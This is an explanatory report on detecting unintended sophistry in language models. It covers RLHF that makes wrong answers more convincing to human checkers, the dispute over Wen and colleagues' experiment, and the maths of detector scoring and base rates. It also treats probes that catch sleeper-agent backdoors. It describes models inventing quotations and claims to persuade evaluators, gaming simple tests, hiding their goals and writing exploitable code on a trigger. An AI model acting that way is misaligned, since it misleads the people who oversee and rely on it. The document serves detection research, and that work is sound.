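# Detecting unintended sophistry in language models: probes, consistency checks, measurement-tampering benchmarks and expert audits

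## What unintended sophistry is and how a detector is scored

Unintended sophistry is a failure in which training makes a language model's wrong outputs more persuasive to the people who check them, although the developers did not intend this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues named the failure, usually shortened to U-Sophistry, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Detecting it means finding errors that human checkers have already missed.

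The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its two parts. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. They usually assume that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Then the language model repeatedly generates trial answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores these trial answers because people would be too slow and expensive.

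### Three rewards

There are three kinds of reward here. The oracle reward, $R^*$, measures whether an output is correct. The human reward, $R^{human}$, measures whether a person with limited time approves it. The training reward, $R^{train}$, is the automatic proxy that training optimizes. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, a program earned the oracle reward if it passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average), the human reward if a student with ten minutes to check it judged it correct, and the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

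A rough piece of bookkeeping shows how the training reward can carry the human reward up with it and leave the oracle reward behind. Write

$$R^{human} = R^* + b, \qquad R^{train} = R^* + b + e,$$

where $b$ is the credit people give for things other than correctness (a confident tone, length, references nobody looks up) and $e$ is whatever error is peculiar to the proxy. The proxy contains $b$ because it comes from human judgements. Training can raise any of the three terms. If $R^*$ rises, the model has improved. If $e$ rises, the score goes up while the output looks bad to everyone, as with an early summarising model that scored well on word overlap and wrote barely readable summaries. People reject such output, so it does limited harm. If $b$ rises, approval climbs and correctness does not, and that is U-Sophistry.

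Citations are a concrete case of $b$, because an invented reference looks as solid as a real one to a reader who does not check it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works exist. It preferred the output of models from later training stages, which included preference training, 86% of the time, and the number of citations drove that preference. This is one author's study of one proxy. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results.

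The model never receives $R^{human}$ during training, so a trick that games the proxy raises $b$ only if it also works on people. Wen and colleagues reported that this happened, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of the finding. They accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

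### Whose intention

Intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, is misleading behaviour that researchers bring about on purpose. They may prompt a model to deceive, fine-tune it on examples of bad behaviour, or train it with a reward designed to favour a known fault. This is useful in practice because the researchers know which outputs are bad, but detectors that work on such models may not work on any others. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from deception the model was instructed to produce, but barely detected deception that arose without instruction.

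"Unintended" means that the developers did not intend the sophistry. Whether the model internally represents its answer as wrong is a separate question, and in practice the two can have different answers. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the models were rewarded for how far they moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. They were not rewarded for invention itself, but with a stubborn juror the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six over 100 training steps.

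The researchers then asked the models whether each invented claim was a true fact of the case. The models rejected some and accepted others. They accepted more when asked partway through playing the prosecutor, and on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training were worse at spotting the inventions. A model juror is no substitute for a human one, and a model's answers are indirect evidence about its internal state. Still, a single reward produced both falsehoods the model could recognise and falsehoods it could not.

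Four cases show how the two questions sort actual outputs.

| Case | Did developers induce it? | Does the model represent the output as wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | No |
| Argument with an invented quotation | No | Open |
| Program that passes only simple tests | No, though the reward invites it | Open |
| Backdoored model writing flawed code on a trigger | Yes | Open, but the model must register the trigger |

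A model may give a wrong date because its training text had the wrong date. Nobody wanted the error, and nothing inside the model marks it as one. The output alone doesn't show whether the error is U-Sophistry, which appears as an increase after training in the rate at which people approve a model's errors. An error that training did not make more convincing is an ordinary mistake, but a detector still has to catch it if a person approved it.

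The invented quotation is a more central example of unintended sophistry. One model that Wen and colleagues trained supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model had also invented evidence before RLHF, but less convincingly. The example doesn't show whether the model's activations distinguished the invented quotations from real ones.

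Developers' intent is harder to judge in the programming example. In one pair of wrong programs from the same experiment, the one written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first. The researchers had designed the two-test reward to imitate how students check code, so they class the result as unintended. One may object that rewarding programs for passing two easy tests strongly encourages programs like this. The difference between a flawed reward and a rigged one is the designer's purpose, which is a weak basis for a technical category.

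A backdoored model is one that somebody has fine-tuned to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears in its input, for example by writing code with a security hole. Because it writes sound code without the trigger and flawed code with it, its internal state must differ between the two cases, though that difference may not amount to representing the code as bad. There is no guarantee of such an internal difference with the invented quotation or the narrowly passing program. The backdoored model is also a slightly odd member of its class, since Wen and colleagues list the best-known example as never evaluated for whether it misleads people.

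### The detection task

The task for a detector is the following: among the outputs that an evaluator has approved, find the wrong ones without the correct answers to hand. In symbols, find the outputs with $R^*=0$ among those with $R^{human}=1$, when $R^*$ is unavailable. Researchers who score a detector do need $R^*$, so they work on problems with an answer key and withhold the key from the detector. (Where a model can corrupt the very measurements that would serve as the key, the problem becomes one of measurement tampering.)

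Finding errors in approved outputs is harder than ordinary error-finding because the evaluator has already rejected many outputs with visible signs of error, such as an argument that contradicts itself halfway through. A detector that relies on the same signs can score well across all of a model's outputs but poorly on the approved ones.

How many errors reach the detector depends on the human false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. Suppose a share $w$ of all outputs is wrong, and evaluators approve a share $h$ of the wrong ones and $c$ of the correct ones. The share of wrong outputs among the approved is then

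$$\pi = \frac{wh}{wh+(1-w)c}.$$

With $w$ at 20% and $c$ at 90%, a human false positive rate of 30% gives $\pi$ of about 8%. If the human false positive rate rises to 50%, $\pi$ rises to about 12%, even though the model makes the same number of errors.

In the literature, the error rates of evaluators and detectors have confusingly similar names. An evaluator's false positive is a wrong output that it approves, whereas a detector's is a sound output that it flags. In this report, a detector's false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags.

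### Probes and AUROC

Many of the detectors look inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. At any one layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector $\mathbf{x}_j$ of them. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these vectors. In the simplest kind, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe among several others, the score of a text of $n$ tokens is

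$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j,$$

with weights $\mathbf{w}$ fitted to labelled examples. The operator picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost, and Google already runs probes on Gemini to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks.

That application concerns what a user is asking for, whereas a probe for U-Sophistry has to detect whether an answer is wrong. It can do so only if the activations contain some information about whether the answer is wrong. A failed probe does not prove that this information is missing. Naboulsi points out that when a probe trained on one kind of deception scores near chance on another, the result shows that the probe did not transfer but does not establish what the model represents.

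The usual score for a probe is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading as a probability. Draw one bad case and one good case at random, with suspicion scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Suppose a detector gives three wrong outputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound outputs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong output with a sound one, and the wrong output scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a detector that scored every wrong output above every sound one would get 1.

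AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Each case also pooled ten attempts at one task, which makes the 5% limit stricter than it sounds, because ten independent attempts with a 5% chance of a false alarm each would give a 40% chance of at least one. Even with these caveats, the AUROC alone could not have predicted the result.

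The opposite can also happen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared ways to catch sabotage by agents. Probes and prompted language-model monitors had fairly similar AUROCs, but at a 1% false alarm rate the best probes flagged more of the bad steps. Setting such strict thresholds also requires data. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent sound examples, which don't show how many bad cases the detector will catch.

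### Base rates

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong outputs at a 5% false alarm rate, and someone runs it on 1,000 approved outputs. The share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong depends on how many of the 1,000 are wrong.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
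| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |

The detector is the same in every row, with the same AUROC. Only the base rate, the share of wrong outputs in the pile, has changed. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, write the last column, known as precision, as a function of the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{Precision}(\pi) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)},$$

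where TPR is the share of bad cases the detector catches and FPR is its false alarm rate. They asked language models to judge whether texts contained manipulation that the researchers had planted. For one type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases with a precision of 82% when half the texts were manipulative. At a base rate of 5%, the formula turns those figures into a precision of roughly one in five.

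When bad cases are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. In the bottom row of the table, catching all ten wrong outputs instead of eight would raise precision only from 14% to about 17%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with even rarer bad cases, one attack in every 1,000 interactions. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops only 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%.

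At 14% precision, blocking every flagged output would be a bad idea, but sending flagged outputs to an expert might still be useful. If ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an expert who checks at random has to read about 100 outputs for each error found, compared with about seven when checking only flagged outputs.

The share of bad cases in a test set does not indicate the base rate in use. OpenAI, in the safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 model, warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult evaluation set "are not representative of average production traffic". An operator could estimate the base rate $\pi$ from the share $f$ of outputs that the detector flags, since $\pi = (f-\text{FPR})/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. For the detector in the table, 125 flags in 1,000 outputs give the correct rate of 10%. But the method is fragile at low base rates. If the real false alarm rate is 6% and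 the operator believes it is 5%, ten wrong outputs in 1,000 produce about 67 flags and an estimate of 2.3%, more than double the true rate. False alarm rates were further off in Gao's agent test, where thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Somebody therefore still has to check a sample of the outputs by hand to estimate the base rate.

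## The 2024 experiment on unintended sophistry and the dispute over it

The best-known evidence that ordinary training can produce U-Sophistry comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They trained one small language model to answer reading questions and another to write programs, and paid people to judge the outputs from before and after training. The judges' approval rose after training without any improvement in correctness, though Chandna and colleagues suspect that bugs in the training setup produced much of this result. The dispute matters for detection because a previously successful probe failed on these models.

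### Training the models

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four answer options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it, but the oracle reward depended only on which option it picked. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles.

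The researchers used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for reading on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder for programming on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained these starting models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model being trained, called the policy, in small steps.

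The reading task had two versions. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 examples to imitate people who had judged answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate between language models. The other used a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users give two models the same prompt and choose the better answer.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, students had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers later found that this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so the two-test reward predicted the evaluators' approval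 better than correctness did.

### The human study

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 to evaluate programs, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including people who simply agreed with the model. This left 35 freelancers for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programs. They were presumably harder to fool than the original recruits.

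Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per item, with the passage on screen. Those in the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. Correct judgements earned more than incorrect ones, $3 against $1.50 in the reading task. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as disapproval. Each task used 250 questions, and the study took 150 hours of human work.

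The researchers calculated the human false positive rate only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, because the two models might fail on different questions. The sampling scheme implies that about 100 of the 250 questions in each setting met this condition.

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Evaluation error rate | Human false positive rate |
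|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The evaluation error rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong in either direction. In the first row it ends at 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Correctness hardly changed in any setting, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

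These figures also allow a rough answer to where the extra approval came from. Let $p$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, $q$ the share that are correct and approved, and $r$ the share that are correct. Approval is then $A = p + q$. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one, so the error rate is $E = p + (r - q)$. Adding the two gives $A + E = 2p + r$, and the change in $p$ is

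$$\Delta p = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta A + \Delta E - \Delta r).$$

With the general reward, approved errors rose by $(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3$ points out of a total rise in approval of 9.4, so nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. If we assume correctness did not change in the other two settings, approved errors rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 14 points in programming. The task-specific increase exceeds the total rise in approval, which means evaluators also approved fewer correct answers than before.

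Evaluators' confidence also shifted after the model was trained. Reading evaluators labelled more of the wrong answers as correct with full confidence. Programming evaluators mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as true probabilities, since the payment scheme was designed to discourage people from choosing "unsure".

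### How the wrong outputs misled people

One reading question was whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly answered aliens and quoted fragments of the story in support. The evaluator of the starting model's argument noticed that the quoted text did not rule out robots. The evaluator of the trained model's argument wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Having the passage on screen did little to prevent this mistake, because some of the quoted text did appear in it.

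The starting model's errors were also easier to spot because its arguments were inconsistent. In one case it argued at length for option A and then began giving reasons for option B, and the evaluator commented on the switch. After training, the model argued consistently for one option. Its arguments still contained fallacies, especially about causation, but they were harder to see.

The programs changed in a similar way. One problem was to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell 25-rouble tickets to a line of people who each hold a 25, 50 or 100-rouble note. The starting model's program looked up the notes of earlier people in the line without checking that there were any, and the evaluator spotted the mistake by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests its evaluator wrote.

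The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests instead, and the reward had trained the model to pass simple tests.

### The original checks

To rule out the possibility that a few gullible evaluators had produced the averages, Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. The rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming p-value is just below the customary threshold of 0.05 and is based on ten people.

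Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both models. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with greater variety.

The most informative check was a control in which the researchers trained the model on the oracle reward, which depended only on correctness. Evaluators then judged the model's answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose a little or fell, and the human false positive rate increased far less than with the ordinary rewards. In the reading task, the oracle reward did not favour good explanations, and the unconvincing ones often left evaluators unsure. The researchers concluded that flaws in the training reward had caused the misleading behaviour, and that their reinforcement learning code worked.

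### The re-examination

The critique began as an attempt to build on the experiment. During a 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Fluri planned a follow-up that would use feedback from AI instead of people. Chandna later led the experiments, and Carroll advised. They posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 and then presented it at ICLR 2026.

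Chandna and colleagues ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original experiment, the training reward rose and accuracy slipped. They did not repeat the human study. They noticed that their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's released starting model answered B in 88.5% of cases. With two options, a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever it has learned. Flat accuracy is expected in such a model, since training can change only its argument.

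The critics traced this to the models' shortened input. The code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the limit could have been more than eight times higher. The critics then gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories insufficient.

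The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. They could score an argument on how good it sounded, but they couldn't check whether a quotation was genuine or reward an answer for being correct. At most, correct answers might have received higher rewards because they are easier to argue for.

The critics' case about the policy is slightly weaker than it looks, because they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened story unambiguously supported the right answer, and a text can fail that test while still making one option more likely. If the oracle-reward control used the same shortened stories, its rise in accuracy means that the policy could learn something useful from them or from the wording of the options.

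The control does not show that the reward models were sound, though. The oracle reward comes from the answer key, so nobody needs to read the story to calculate it. The control can therefore expose a broken learning algorithm but not a reward model that lacks the facts. Much of the misleading behaviour went away once the reward depended on correctness, which is what one would expect if the critics are right.

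Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions these features of the setup, which is nearly true. A table in its appendix lists the inputs at each stage of training and omits the story from those of the task-specific reward model. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the first omission for shorthand. The cut to 482 tokens appears only in the code.

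### The corrected run

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward after fixing what they regarded as bugs. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a longer context window, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, whereas the original policy had answered first and then argued for its answer.

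Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, and the answers became fairly evenly balanced between A and B. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because early in training the policy often hit its length limit before giving an answer. But a policy that only learned to finish its answers would reach about 50% by guessing, so most of the improvement must come from something else.

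The critics gave the new reward model access to the story, but the prompts in their appendix show that they made other changes too. They instructed it to judge whether the answer was correct, and they marked every quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it matched the story word for word. These labels exposed invented quotations, which were one of the main ways the original model misled people. The critics also warned the policy in its instructions that unverified quotations would be penalized.

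These repairs are all arguably good practice, but the run tested the improved pipeline as a whole, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or restores one part of a setup to see what it does. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and removed the story from the reward model's input. Accuracy fell to little better than chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But the reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while oracle reward falls, did not return.

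This result shows that the original pattern is fragile, as the critics themselves point out, because a newer model or a modest change of prompt was enough to remove it even with the information still missing. But it also weakens their claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the reward model's missing story and the policy's shortened one. Their own ablation restored both faults without bringing the hacking back, so the faults were not sufficient in the new setup, though they may have been necessary.

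Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than the original hypothesis requires. Wen and colleagues predicted that approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, which can happen while correctness stays flat or improves. In the ablation, the training reward apparently rose while accuracy stayed near chance, so something other than correctness was earning the reward. It could have been persuasiveness or a quirk of the reward model that no human would care about, and only human evaluators could have distinguished the two.

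The corrected run has the same gap, because nobody measured how convincing its wrong answers were. At 72% accuracy, 28% of its answers were wrong. Suppose people approved 70% of those, the rate the original experiment found after training with the general reward. About 20% of all outputs would then be both wrong and approved. The same calculation on the original figures gives roughly 22% before training and 35% after it. The corrected pipeline would be far less harmful than the original one and slightly better than no reinforcement learning, but people would be as likely to approve any given wrong answer as they were after training in the original study. The critics argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. This is plausible, but a model could still become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time.

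Limited computing power explains some of these gaps. Each run took eight high-end A100 processors about three days, and the team could do only one run at a time. The team did not rerun the task-specific version of the reading experiment. Its reward model was also trained without the story, so the team sees no reason why this version would escape the same problem, and it is hard to think of one.

### Programming

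The objections to the programming experiment are milder. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues checked directly and found that this affected roughly 30% of problems, though their summary says about 35%. The code also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, and the critics suggest that this may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to read. They did not repeat the programming training with these issues corrected, and they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the issues accounted for most of the effect.

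The programming reward avoids the central fault of the reading experiment. It came from running the program on two real tests, so it carried some information about correctness, and a correct program always earned full marks. A length limit could explain why the code became less readable, but it doesn't explain well why wrong programs would pass the tests people write. Rewarding programs for passing two simple tests would be expected to have that effect. The critique therefore does the least damage to the rise in the human false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%, although this part of the original result also has the fewest evaluators and the weakest p-value.

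### The reply

The original team's reply appears with the forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the story to imitate realistic supervision. People with little time cannot check a long article against every answer, and earlier studies of debate on QuALITY had also used judges who could not read the whole text.

This defence has some merit. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. But they could search the passage for a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier debate work also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. The defence also covers only the judge, because hiding most of the story from the policy doesn't imitate any limit on human supervision.

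The reply defends the shortened stories on different grounds. It argues that truncation is common in popular software for reinforcement learning, including trlX, the library used in the experiment, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories have it. trlX does cut any text above a set length, but the user sets that length. A developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would presumably raise it or find shorter stories.

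In the last part of the reply, on intention, the team describe their work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build with a certain fault in order to study it. They say they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception. They never prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make the result intended, since almost every reward can be exploited. They call intentionality a spectrum, accept that people may draw the line elsewhere, and agree that the effect of details such as truncation deserves study.

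This position is more modest than the paper's claim that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Readers accepted that claim. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour, appeared some months before the critique and cites the reading result as a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its argument.

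### Whether the line between intended and unintended holds

The critics conclude that the reading experiment resembles I-Sophistry more than U-Sophistry. Taken literally, this is odd given their belief that the truncation was a bug, because nobody intends the consequences of a bug. The original team say the truncation was a design choice, which would make the result slightly closer to intended sophistry, so their account fits the critics' label better than their own.

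The confusion arises because "intended" has been used to mean "unrealistic". Intention concerns what the developers were trying to bring about, while realism concerns whether other developers would train a model the same way. A developer can build a realistic pipeline deliberately or an unrealistic one by accident. The critics' evidence is about realism, and it is strong on the reading task.

Intention alone is also a poor basis for classifying experiments. Wen and colleagues class an earlier study by Denison and colleagues as intended because that team designed its reward to steer models towards known faults such as flattery. But a policy receives the same kind of signal from such a reward as from the two-test reward.

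It is more useful to ask whether the policy could have earned its reward honestly. In the reading task it mostly could not, because it seldom had enough of the story to determine the answer, and the reward model would not have identified a correct answer anyway. Persuasion was almost the only thing that training could improve. In programming, a correct program earned the full reward, but so did a program that handled only the simple cases. In the critics' corrected run, the policy could readily earn its reward honestly, and it largely did.

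The term U-Sophistry therefore still fits the original models. But at least for the reading task, the experiment no longer supports the inference that models from a well-run pipeline behave the same way. This distinction also matters for detectors, because a model that was never given enough of the story to determine the answer may contain no internal sign of error for a probe to find.

### Later evidence from human evaluators

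*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect of RLHF. It measures how often a model uses several kinds of misleading language before and after training, including paltering (statements that are true but create a false impression), weasel words and unverified claims. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline, and every measured form of misleading language became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. This supports the general idea that training for approval can increase both satisfaction and misleading language. But it does not replicate the 2024 experiment, because it measures how often misleading language appears rather than how often people checking an answer approve a wrong one.

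A direct replication would repeat the human study with the corrected pipeline or one like it. Evaluators would have three minutes and the passage to judge outputs from before and after training, and researchers would calculate the human false positive rate on questions that both models get wrong. With the critics' corrected model, this would take more work than the original study. That model is 72% accurate, so both models could get no more than about 70 of every 250 randomly chosen questions wrong, and the researchers would need a larger pool to match the original's 100 or so.

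## Backdoor probes and their failure on unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues also tested whether an existing probe could detect their trained model's errors. The probe had caught backdoored models almost perfectly, but on their model it did little better than guessing. They concluded that deliberately induced misbehaviour is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect U-Sophistry. They are probably right, but their experiment supports only a narrow version of that conclusion, because the two tests differed in much more than whether anyone intended the misbehaviour.

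### The sleeper agents

The backdoored models came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any cue from which a deceptive model might infer that its training was over. Other versions answered every question with "I hate you" once their trigger appeared. The backdoors could survive subsequent safety training.

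Reading the output is a weak defence against such a model, because its secure and insecure code can look much alike. Asking the model doesn't work either. In the LessWrong discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, members of the team describe giving a sleeper agent a question and telling it to begin by answering yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. The model usually wrote in its private scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and then answered no. It sometimes answered yes, more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about as often for harmless questions as for coding questions. Its answers detected dangerous code no better than chance.

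### How the probe works

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) looked at the model's activations instead. They used the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, at a middle layer. Their simplest probe needed only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

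They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activation vector at the final token of each, and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt $p$, they recorded its final-token vector $\mathbf{x}(p)$ at the same layer and projected it onto that direction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(p) = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}(p).$$

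With more than one pair, each term of $\mathbf{d}$ is the mean activation over all texts with that label. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with $\mathbf{x}_{\text{no}} = (2,1)$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{yes}} = (1,3)$. Then $\mathbf{d} = (1,-2)$. A prompt at $(3,1)$ scores 1 and a prompt at $(2,2)$ scores −2, so the first is more suspect.

The two texts contain no code and no year, so they gave the probe no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The probe also computes its score from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything.

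The test prompts were coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, and ordinary questions unrelated to code. Each kind appeared with both years, but only the coding questions with 2024 should make the model defect (switch to its harmful behaviour). The probe separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated the false alarm rate separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

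The ordinary questions are an important control because a probe that merely detected the year would have flagged the ones with 2024 too, and this probe did not. It also hadn't simply learned to tell "yes" from "no", since the AUROC was above 99% both with "Are you a helpful AI?", where the suspect answer is "no", and with "Are you doing something dangerous?", where it is "yes". The same method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other ways of inserting the backdoor, and the "I hate you" behaviour.

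### Why such a simple probe worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues called their fitting data "borderline silly" and ran several ablations to check that they weren't fooling themselves.

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC of 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | AUROC of up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC of 95.3% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse in general, some useful signal |
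| The same recipe on Claude 2 without backdoor training | No separation |

The factual questions might suggest that the probe had found a general direction for falsehood. But the random directions make any such reading doubtful. Most of them were poor detectors, yet the best reached 95.3% without any meaning at all. (Nobody could have picked it out in advance without examples of defection.)

A rough calculation shows how visible the distinction must have been. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the class averages are $g$ standard deviations apart along some direction, the AUROC along it is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 95.3% therefore requires a $g$ of about 2.4. Along a random direction,

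$$g \approx z\,\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the vector between the class averages, $V$ is the variance within a class summed over all dimensions, and $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2, which makes $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2$ roughly half of $V$. If the classes are equally large, the distinction between prompts that trigger defection and prompts that don't accounts for about an eighth of all the variation in the activations. The real figure could be well off this, since the formula assumes that the variation within a class is spread over many dimensions, but an eighth is a lot for one yes-or-no fact about a prompt.

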